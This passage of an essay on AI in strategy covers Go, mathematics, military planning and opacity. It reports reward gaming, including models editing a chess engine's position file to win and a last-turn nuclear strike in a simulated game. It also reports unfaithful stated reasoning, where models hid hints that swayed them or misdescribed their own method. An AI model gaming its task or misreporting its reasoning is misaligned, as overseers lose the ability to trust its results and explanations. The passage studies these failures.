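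The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came about two months later and doesn't fit easily into either group, because it proves a statement rather than refuting one and needed a tool that didn't yet exist. In November a startup announced that an internal Claude model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson writes that some specialists had built research programmes around that problem, though he thinks people would very likely have solved it given some more years.

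These results overturn the essay's division into two groups, but not quite its claim about theory. A new code is a new tool inside an established theory, and neither proof reorganises its subject as Kekulé's ring did. An idea that does change a field could go unrecognised for months because the papers are so hard to understand. By October OpenAI had released work on 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected on Planet Musings (2026), complains that most of these papers are long, technical and extremely hard to read.

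### New because something was broken

Sometimes a solution is new and surprising and scores very well only because it exploits a mistake in the goal or the simulator. OpenAI researchers described an early case in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams of simulated agents learned hide-and-seek by self-play in an area with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. The agents earned no points directly for using the boxes or ramps.

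Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and any box they were gripping moved with them. In response, the hiders began to lock the boxes too.

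Language models have found similar shortcuts. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told several models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models edited the file that stored the position to give themselves a winning one.

A tester can tell a discovery from an exploit by finding the feature of the setting that the solution depends on, changing it to match the situation people care about, and trying the solution again with everything else the same. The solution is a discovery if it still works and an exploit if it doesn't. The table applies this test to four cases, including the game in which GPT-5.2 won disputed mining rights with a nuclear strike on the last turn. The results in it are our expectations, because nobody has published these exact tests.

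| Solution | What it depends on | Change to make | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a barricade by ramp | Ramps that bear weight | None, real ramps do too | Still works |
| Box surfing | Agents that can push off from nothing | Allow pushing only from the ground | Fails |
| Editing the chess file | Access to the stored position | Keep the position on another computer | Fails |
| Nuclear strike on the last turn | No later turns, and a score that ignores deaths | Continue the game and count the dead | Probably fails |

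The test works only if someone can identify what the solution depends on. When nobody knows what a simulator gets wrong, the best substitute is to try the plan in several simulators built by different teams, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

A milder version of this problem arises in mathematics when a conjecture's wording leaves a loophole. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of the model's written reasoning, includes a passage on whether the unit distance conjecture might have one. A disproof that relied on a loophole would have been correct and new but worth very little, since mathematicians would have reworded the conjecture. The model's counterexample disproves the conjecture under any reasonable wording.

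In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that is harder to classify. Strassler reports that it answers one of the Millennium Prize problems in a sense, but that some people object to an assumption it relies on. The same test applies in principle, since mathematicians could remove the assumption and see whether any of the argument still holds.

### What mathematics has that contests lack

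A strategy may lose its value once it becomes known, because rivals can change their own strategies in response. Mathematical results keep their value when others learn of them. A better arrangement of Erdős's points remains better, and the three inputs that refute the Jacobian conjecture will always give the same output.

Having an opponent also makes it harder to say what counts as an exploit. The Go expert who trapped KataGo's stones didn't break any rules or rely on an error in the scoring software. The method was a real way to win, but only against an opponent with the same weakness. Unlike a proof, which holds for every case it claims to cover, a strategy that has beaten fifty opponents may lose to the next one.

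Failed attempts do limited harm in mathematics because reliable checks can remove wrong proofs. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, observes that AI has done its best independent work by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Wood warns that the successes don't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. A government facing a blockade might also get ten plans from a model, one of them brilliant, but it can try only one and has no comparable way to identify the brilliant one beforehand.

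Once mathematicians have settled the wording, they also agree on what they are trying to prove. People in a crisis often disagree about what would count as winning, so a plan can look excellent to some of them and terrible to others.

Game theorists can sometimes prove that a strategy is the best possible in a game with fixed rules and known payoffs, and AI systems may well find new proofs of this kind. But such a proof applies only to the game as written, so it can't establish that a real rival wants what the payoffs assume or has only the options in the model.

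## Whether machines widen or narrow the options people consider

Machines could widen the options people consider by proposing plans that nobody had thought of, or narrow them by giving everyone the same advice. In Go they appear to have done both. Professionals now leave familiar sequences earlier than they did just before 2016, but they also rely on a much smaller set of corner patterns.

### What more options are worth

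Suppose the values of the available options follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and we measure each value in standard deviations above or below the average. Someone who picks at random gets 0 on average. Someone who knows every option's true value and picks the best gets 0.85 on average from 3 options, 1.54 from 10 and 2.51 from 100. Going from 3 options to 10 adds 0.69, and the next 90 options add only 0.97.

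These figures assume that the options are independent. Plans from a single source usually share assumptions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Let ρ be the correlation between the values of any two options. Each value is then the sum of a part that all the options share, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. Choosing well can't improve the shared part, so the average gain from taking the best of n options is

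gain = √(1 − ρ) · E(n)

where E(n) is the gain from n independent options. If ρ is 0.8, 100 options are worth 1.12, slightly less than five independent ones.

A long list also helps only if the chooser can recognise a good option on it. If the chooser's scores correlate with the true values at r, the average gain from n independent options is r · E(n). A poor judge with r = 0.3 who picks the best-looking of 100 options gains 0.75 standard deviations on average, less than the 0.80 a good judge with r = 0.95 gains from only three. The poor judge will also be disappointed, because an option that looked 2.51 standard deviations better than average will typically be only 0.75 better.

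Similar options are harder to judge, since the differences between them shrink while the judge's errors stay the same size. If those errors are independent from one option to the next, the two formulas combine into

gain = (1 − ρ) · E(n) / √(1/r² − ρ)

| Options | Perfect judge | Good judge (r = 0.95) | Poor judge (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 independent | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10 independent | 1.54 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
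| 100 independent | 2.51 | 2.38 | 0.75 |
| 100 with correlation 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.16 |

The poor judge gains less from a hundred similar plans than from three different ones. The value of real strategies may not follow a bell curve, though. When a few options are far better than the rest, as in some new businesses, a long list is worth more than the table suggests.

The calculation is about one person's choice. A player who learns ten openings from a computer has more options than before, but if every player drops their old openings for the same ten, the community as a whole has fewer.

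### New moves in professional Go

The best evidence on whether machines widen the options people consider comes from Go, where professionals' moves are on record from decades before the machines arrived as well as since. AlphaGo revived the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone close to a corner the opponent has already begun to claim. The invasion secures the corner at once, but players had long thought the textbook sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played it early anyway, and DeepMind (2017) reported that the idea proved sound on deeper inspection.

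In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves played by Go professionals from 1950 to 2021 to find out how common such changes were. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They also found where each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the records.

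The quality of play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to make their first new move earlier in the game, although the growing stock of past games should have pushed it later. Before 2016, the chance of winning was on average 0.61 percentage points lower after these new moves than after other moves. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points. Players were therefore experimenting more and losing much less by it, though a typical new move was still no better than a familiar one.

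Players might have achieved this by memorising what the machines played. The share of moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40%, is a poor measure of copying because most of the games took place before any program was worth copying. Shin and colleagues ran better tests. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Play also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 machine moves to the records as if they had come before 2016, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new.

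These tests make wholesale copying unlikely, but players could still be copying on a smaller scale. A player who puts a memorised pattern in each corner may easily produce a whole board that nobody has seen before.

### Who learned, and when

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 gave professionals a handful of games to study but no program to practise with. The first public program stronger than the best humans was a version of Leela released in February 2017. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used that date as the dividing point in a study of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. The rules forbid computer help during a match, so any improvement had to come from what players had learned beforehand.

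Before Leela's release, professionals' first 30 moves in a game each lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best choice. After the release, this loss fell by 0.76 points, or 31%. Players chose the program's first suggestion more often, made fewer serious errors, and lost less on their worst move. The improvement was largest early in the game, where the same positions recur often enough for study to help.

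Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. This is evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because an unrelated change would be unlikely to help mainly the young just after February 2017. The comparison is imperfect, since many older players used the programs too. Weaker professionals also improved more than stronger ones, perhaps because they had more mistakes to correct.

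### The same corners

In a later study, *The dual edges of AI*, the same team (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether play had become more uniform. They examined the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, using professional games from 2003 to 2021. In the 15 years before Leela, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Their share then jumped to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most popular was almost unknown before 2017 but soon accounted for 18.7% of corners.

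The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to professionals going from 200 equally common patterns to 20. The effect was stronger among the best players. In 2021, ten patterns made up 67% of the corners played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the programs show which pattern is better without explaining why, so a player needs great skill to know how to continue from it.

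Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a different pattern in a longer record, which covers only the first two moves of 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Opening variety had been falling since the 1980s and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. The arrival of strong programs brought a moderate increase in variety. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its earlier level.

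The two results are compatible. The first two stones only set the general direction of a game, and several choices are probably about equally good. The next few moves in a corner are much easier to get wrong, so a program's advice about them is more useful. These corner moves also recur often enough for players to memorise them.

Beheim links the earlier decline to changes in how players were connected, as many small groups merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes from this that any account blaming AI for convergence has to separate the program's effect from that of the networks through which its advice spread. The network explanation is a good reason not to blame AI for the long decline in opening variety. It is less persuasive for the corners, where concentration had been flat for 15 years and jumped as soon as players got the programs.

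*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found a similar pattern in online chess. Players with more exposure to computer feedback on their games tended to use a less varied set of openings (a correlation of −0.59). Variety across the whole platform also fell as players gained experience with the feedback.

Whether this narrowing is a loss depends on what the players gave up. They are no worse off without a corner pattern that loses points, and Choi and colleagues found that the new patterns were better balanced between the two sides than the old ones. Players also spent less time on the corners and more on the later stages, where preparation helps little. According to *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), professionals, much like the strongest programs, now sustain positions in which the stones across the board depend more strongly on one another. But if the programs have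 misjudged a popular pattern, most professionals will share the mistake, and few will play the alternatives that could expose it.

### Sameness across language models

With language models the worry is more immediate, since hundreds of millions of people put similar questions to a handful of them. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

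Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing several models may therefore add little real variety. But the paper's baseline for its scores is pairs of answers to different requests, which score only about 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will easily score higher because they are about the same thing.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, calculated a fairer baseline from pairs of the original models' answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness thus comes from answering the same question. Some of it is real, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs.

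Counting how often the same idea recurs is more revealing. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Nobody knows how often people would give the same answer today. The researchers tried to find out by paying people online to write metaphors, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that most replies came from language models.

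None of these similarity scores can replace ρ in the formulas above, because they measure how alike two texts are in meaning, not whether two plans succeed or fail together. Two invasion plans might read almost identically and differ only in the landing beach, yet that difference could make one succeed and the other fail.

### Uniform business advice

Business advice is closer to strategy than metaphors are. In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported that language models tend to recommend fashionable strategies whatever the company's situation, which they called "trendslop". They ran 15,000 simulations with seven models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). Each question contrasted two approaches, such as long-term and short-term growth, or using technology to replace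 workers' tasks and using it to help workers.

The seven models usually clustered around the same choice from case to case, which suggests they were not responding to the details of each one. Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often changed little. Levina, in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, compares the models to a newly qualified MBA who repeats what is popular.

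The finding is about choosing between two given options, so it doesn't show that models would be bad at suggesting a third. Some of the popular answers may also have been right in most of the cases. The summaries include no comparison with human consultants, who can also be swayed by fashion. But human consultants would probably not all favour the same fashion, and a company that gets identical answers from seven models may not realise that it has something closer to one opinion than seven.

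The researchers still think models are useful for generating alternatives and finding blind spots, provided that managers know the models' biases and counteract them.

### How a company can stop looking

An AI system with a vast catalogue of ideas could still end up using very few of them. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, an article in Strategy Science, presents a mathematical model of an industry where every firm lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a finite catalogue of business models, possibly numbering in the trillions, and a set of theories about how well each would do. It picks one, sees how that one does but not how the others would have done, updates its beliefs and picks again.

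The agents eventually settle into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent predicts almost perfectly how the business models it uses will perform, and makes the best choices available given its beliefs. But its beliefs about the models it has never tried may be quite wrong, and nothing it observes will correct them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A company earns $10 million a year from its current approach. Its AI agent estimates that an untested approach has a 10% chance of earning $14 million a year and a 90% chance of earning $4 million. A one-year trial would show which is true. The company would earn $5 million on average during the trial, $5 million less than it earns now. If the trial succeeds, the company gains an extra $4 million in every later year, which is worth $40 million today at a discount rate of 10%. A 10% chance of that gain is worth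 $4 million, less than the trial's expected cost, so the agent reasonably declines. If the new approach would in fact have earned $14 million, the company forgoes $4 million a year forever, even though all the agent's forecasts come true.

An agent that initially put the chance of success above 12% would have run the trial. In an industry of independent managers, somebody would probably be that optimistic, and the others could learn from the result. If every firm's agent came from the same few developers and started with similar beliefs, they might all skip the trial. This inference combines the model with the evidence on uniform advice, and nobody has yet observed the effect in a real industry.

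The article distinguishes between new business models that an agent can build with its existing catalogue and those that become possible only when someone adds to it. An agent that knows about low-price retailers and high-quality retailers might combine them into a shop that offers good quality at a fair price. But if its catalogue doesn't distinguish between buyers who want different kinds of quality, the agent can't propose different shops for different tastes until a manager adds that distinction. Such an addition can start a new round of experiments. It also puts present profits at risk, so managers may rationally leave a lucrative arrangement alone even when they know they could change it.

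The article assumes that people can sense what a catalogue is missing and that present AI systems can't. Most of its evidence for this is research from 2024 and earlier, and the new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture makes the assumption harder to defend. The lock-in result doesn't depend on this assumption, because it comes from learning only about the choices one makes. The article acknowledges that human organisations have the same problem. One way to avoid it is to run a cheap experiment. If the company in the example could learn as much from a trial in a tenth of its shops, the expected cost would fall to $0.5 million, and the trial would clearly be worth running.

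### Machine-made military plans

Military planners have more reason than most to want unusual options, because an enemy can prepare for the obvious ones. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of War, runs the SCEPTER programme to find "novel and surprising" courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. DARPA's *SCEPTER* page describes software agents that explore simplified simulations 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, in scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. A few of the best plans then go to more detailed simulators and human reviewers.

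The quality of the simplified simulation, which scores plans in the first round, therefore matters more than the number of plans. If its scores are only weakly related to how plans would do in a real war, searching more plans adds little. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI*, which describes the programme in its early days, shows that people also limit the search. At one contractor, a retired Air Force master sergeant drew a flowchart of almost a thousand events for the software to explore. The software could find paths through the chart that the sergeant had never imagined, but not an event that the chart left out. In the lock-in article's terms, such a path would be new within an existing catalogue.

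In May, DARPA called for proposals for a newer programme, DISCORD, which aims to produce a range of "genuinely diverse strategies" instead of one optimised solution (*DISCORD*, 2026). Commanders could then switch plans as conditions changed, and would be harder for enemies to predict. The option-value calculation doesn't include this benefit because it counts only the best plan. A second-best plan has value when the best one fails, provided that the two don't fail for the same reason.

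The US Air Force has published results from its DASH trials. In DASH-2, in July 2025, AI tools matched weapons to targets. In DASH-3, that September, they wrote courses of action for problems such as protecting a drifting ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. The table's DASH-2 figures come from Major General Robert Claude, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and its DASH-3 figures come from Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

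| Trial | Planner | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Human staff | About 16 minutes | 3 plans |
| DASH-2 | AI tools | About 8 seconds | 10 plans, not all viable |
| DASH-3 | Human staff | About 19 minutes | 48% of plans viable |
| DASH-3 | Best AI tool | Under 1 minute | 97% of plans viable |

The tools were clearly faster. Their advantage in quality is harder to judge, for reasons that Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and put them under considerable time pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of that material so that its software could read it. The experiment also compared typical human performance with the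 best of several tools. It supports the modest conclusion that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task.

A plan can also be "viable", in that it is feasible with the available fuel, time and weapons, and still be a poor idea. The organisers did not fully include weather in the simulation, and people added its effects by hand. In DASH-2 the tools' mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer could easily miss them. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing a plan that forces can carry out.

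Breadth depends mostly on how much the plans differed from one another, which the published accounts don't cover. In DASH-2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. If most were the same attack with a different aircraft or route, and their values had a correlation of 0.95, the best of the 300 would be about 0.64 standard deviations better than the average plan, less than the best of three independent plans. Reviewing 6,000 solutions for even one minute each would take a person 100 hours, so in practice software would have to discard most of them before anyone looked.

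People may also stop producing plans of their own. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, said the tools gave planners "a solid starting point to build from". A good starting point saves time, but every plan built from it will probably share its assumptions.

### Training and asking for breadth

Training a system only to win does not reward it for keeping a second good plan once it has found a first. AlphaZero's opening moves became less varied as it trained, although separate training runs settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez. Training several copies and keeping them all is therefore a simple way to get some variety, at least where several options are about equally good.

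Developers can also reward variety directly. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a version of AlphaZero that trains a group of chess players instead of one. The researchers average the board positions each player reaches over many games, including where the pieces stand and whether castling is still possible. The training objective favours players whose averages differ. The resulting players put their kings and pawns in noticeably different places. For military planning, developers would have to decide which differences count, since a system rewarded for any difference could produce trivial ones.

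It is less clear which part of training makes language models alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or learn from one another's output, but developers don't publish enough detail to check. They argue that changing how models are trained would preserve variety more reliably than leaving users to adjust the settings, but they did not test any such change, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out.

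Users can try to get more varied ideas themselves, and the weakest method is asking one model the same question repeatedly. Using models from different developers probably helps a little, since the lowest similarity scores between models, around 0.71, are about the same as those between different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model to avoid clichés or to work out what most models would say and do something else. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

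Asking for several options in a single answer looks more promising. In the metaphor experiment, 132 of the 750 answers listed several comparisons, although the request was for only one. Of the 37 different comparisons across all the answers, 26 appeared only in these lists. Most of the lists came from five of the 15 models, so the pattern may partly reflect those models' habits. Still, it makes sense, because a model that has already written "river" can avoid repeating it, whereas a model starting afresh is likely to write "river" again. Nobody seems to have tested this on strategic plans. The business study offered only two choices per question, which left no room for a third.

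People should probably write down their own options before they see the machine's. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes a caption-writing contest in which people produced more ideas with less effort when a language model helped them. The funniest captions came mostly from people, yet teams of people and models took the top places. Writing captions is very different from military or business strategy, but the result fits the option-value calculation, because a few ideas from a second, independent source can add more than many more from the first.

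Asking what single event would ruin each plan is a better way to judge how broad a list is than counting the plans. If a government has twelve plans for getting supplies through a blockade and all of them need the same port to stay open, they are variations of a single plan.

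## Opacity, and learning what the machine knows

A planner has to know what a plan depends on to find the one event that would ruin it, and those dependencies can be hard to discover when the plan comes from a machine. Opacity means that the people concerned cannot know why a system chose what it chose. It differs from unfamiliarity. The rule that refutes the Jacobian conjecture was unfamiliar but easy to check, while how the model arrived at it is still opaque.

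### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person to know all this. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) argues that opacity comes in degrees. A commander who knows half the reasons for a recommendation is better placed to judge it than one who knows none.

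Because the definition refers to a particular person and time, a plan can be clear to a programmer and opaque to the general who has to approve it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, stresses the time, and counts a process as opaque if the decision-maker can't follow its steps from input to output soon enough to use them. AlphaZero searches about 3.6 million positions in one minute, far too many for a person to go through before deciding.

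In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) considers Humphreys's definition too narrow. If opacity meant only not knowing the steps, AlphaZero's network would not be opaque to someone who had inspected every multiplication in it, even if they still did not understand why it prefers one bishop move to another. Planners need that understanding more than the multiplications, because it lets them judge when the recommendation should change.

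### Four obstacles and their remedies

Alvarado (2021) points out in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that earlier accounts have blamed opacity on users' lack of technical skill, on poor working practices or on human nature. Each cause would need a different remedy. Four obstacles matter most for strategic advice, and several can affect the same recommendation.

| Obstacle | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
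| People can't see the process | AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary | Access for users or independent inspectors |
| The process is too long to follow | Millions of positions in one search | A summary of the main lines, with software to check the rest |
| The system misreports its process | A model describes a method it did not use | Experiments on suspected causes, or tools that read internal activity |
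| The process uses concepts people lack | A chess plan that grandmasters call unnatural | Teaching, usually by examples |

A remedy for one obstacle may not help with another. Publishing a network's weights won't help a reader who lacks the concepts to understand the network. A short summary makes a long process easier to follow, but leaves the reader worse off if it is false.

In ordinary software, engineers divide a long program into modules and check each one separately, so that nobody has to follow the whole program at once. Training does not divide a neural network like this, so researchers have to look for its parts afterwards.

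### What AlphaZero represents and people don't

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn a concept they lack, because it has centuries of recorded human knowledge and a fairly reliable way to judge moves. Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero in a study published as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025. They call what people know H and what the machine knows M, and draw the two as overlapping circles.

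| Part of the diagram | What it contains | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| In both H and M | Shared knowledge | A queen is worth about nine pawns |
| In H only | Knowledge only people have | How to set a trap for a tired opponent |
| In M only | Machine-unique knowledge | When to abandon an attack and regroup on the other side of the board |

The last example comes from a position where most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the weakened king. AlphaZero moved its queen back and slowly shifted its pieces to the opposite side. This plan reduced the pressure and gave the opponent time to respond, but it was the only way to keep an advantage.

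To check whether the M-only region contained anything, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions in its activity, a rough measure of the number of concepts. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The two sets of positions were about equally varied before they entered the network (728 directions against 730). This suggests that the M-only region is not empty, but an extra direction could also represent something useless.

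### How to find a concept without knowing what it is

The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v · z, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the position.

They began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it, 75 Elo points behind, preferred different moves. Whatever explained the difference, AlphaZero must have learned it late in training. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and some lines that it rejected, and looked for a v with

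v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at each step along the lines. For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way. The researchers ignored rejected lines that were almost as good as the chosen one, since the choice between them could have been arbitrary. Of all the lists that satisfied the conditions, they picked the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs. Such a list is usually sparse, which means that most of its entries are zero.

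The smallest list that meets these conditions as written is all zeros, which is useless because it gives 0 ≥ 0 every time. To exclude it, we can require the chosen line to score at least 1 more than the rejected line.

Suppose the network produces only two numbers per position, (3, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 3) for the rejected one. The difference is (1, −2), so the problem is to make |v₁| + |v₂| as small as possible while

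v₁ − 2v₂ ≥ 1

Using only the first number gives v = (1, 0), with a total size of 1. Using only the second gives v = (0, −0.5), with a total size of 0.5. Weight on the second number has twice the effect of the same weight on the first, so no mixture has a smaller total size and the answer is (0, −0.5). This means the chosen line is better because it lowers the second number.

If we add another rejected line, whose difference from the chosen one is (2, 1), the answer (0, −0.5) fails because it gives −0.5. The smallest list that satisfies both conditions is (0.6, −0.2). Each extra condition makes it harder for an accidental pattern to pass, which is why Schut and colleagues compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different depths.

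After finding a v, the researchers searched for other positions where it separated the chosen line from a rejected one. These positions, called prototypes, serve as examples of the concept v represents, so nobody has to put it into words.

### Two filters

Most candidate concepts represent something people already know or apply to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero whose top-ranked move matched AlphaZero's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

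This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For concepts that passed, brief training raised the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the choice of examples mattered as well as the teacher's quality.

The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers took the main directions of network activity in human games and tried to rebuild v from them. They did the same with AlphaZero's games and subtracted one error from the other:

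novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts left by the teachability filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score describes what happens in human games, which isn't quite the same as what humans know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but seldom get a chance to play it.

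### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to people. A chess writer's post about the preprint, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, different for each person.

They first chose a move in each of four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, with no name or explanation for the idea behind them. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

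| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Everyone improved overall, but not on every concept. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If studying made no difference and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of those ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 (a measure of how far chance could shift that average). Their own counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

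Even a real gain could have causes other than learning the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided them at random. The grandmasters may also have learned more generally that these puzzles reward strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves.

A control group would help show what the grandmasters learned. Other grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines from random positions and then take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks but not for the people. They fairly describe the human study as a proof of concept. It suggests that top players can plausibly learn something from AlphaZero's examples in a few sessions, but it doesn't establish what they learned.

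One puzzle illustrates the difficulty. The grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king, so a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

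*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that a missing concept explains the grandmaster's choice. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster may not have calculated far enough to see that one pawn made the difference. Researchers could test this by showing players the position after the sacrifice and asking which side is better. Players who judge it correctly probably knew the concept but missed the moves leading to that position.

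### Whether stated reasoning reveals the cause

People could learn from AlphaZero only by studying examples of its play, whereas a language model can explain its advice in words. The explanation is useful if it describes what produced the advice, but experiments since 2025 have found that it often does not.

In one experiment that year, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but someone reading their reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

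Another approach is to look inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, which also gives the right answer but was not the method it had used.

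A model's explanation can differ from its actual computation without any intent to deceive. Claude learned to add through training, but it learned to describe addition from human text about how people add. Explanations of strategic advice could be wrong for the same reason. A model might recommend a blockade because the briefing resembles a famous crisis, then justify it with an argument about supply lines from a textbook. The rationales for nuclear escalation that Payne recorded may likewise not be the models' actual reasons.

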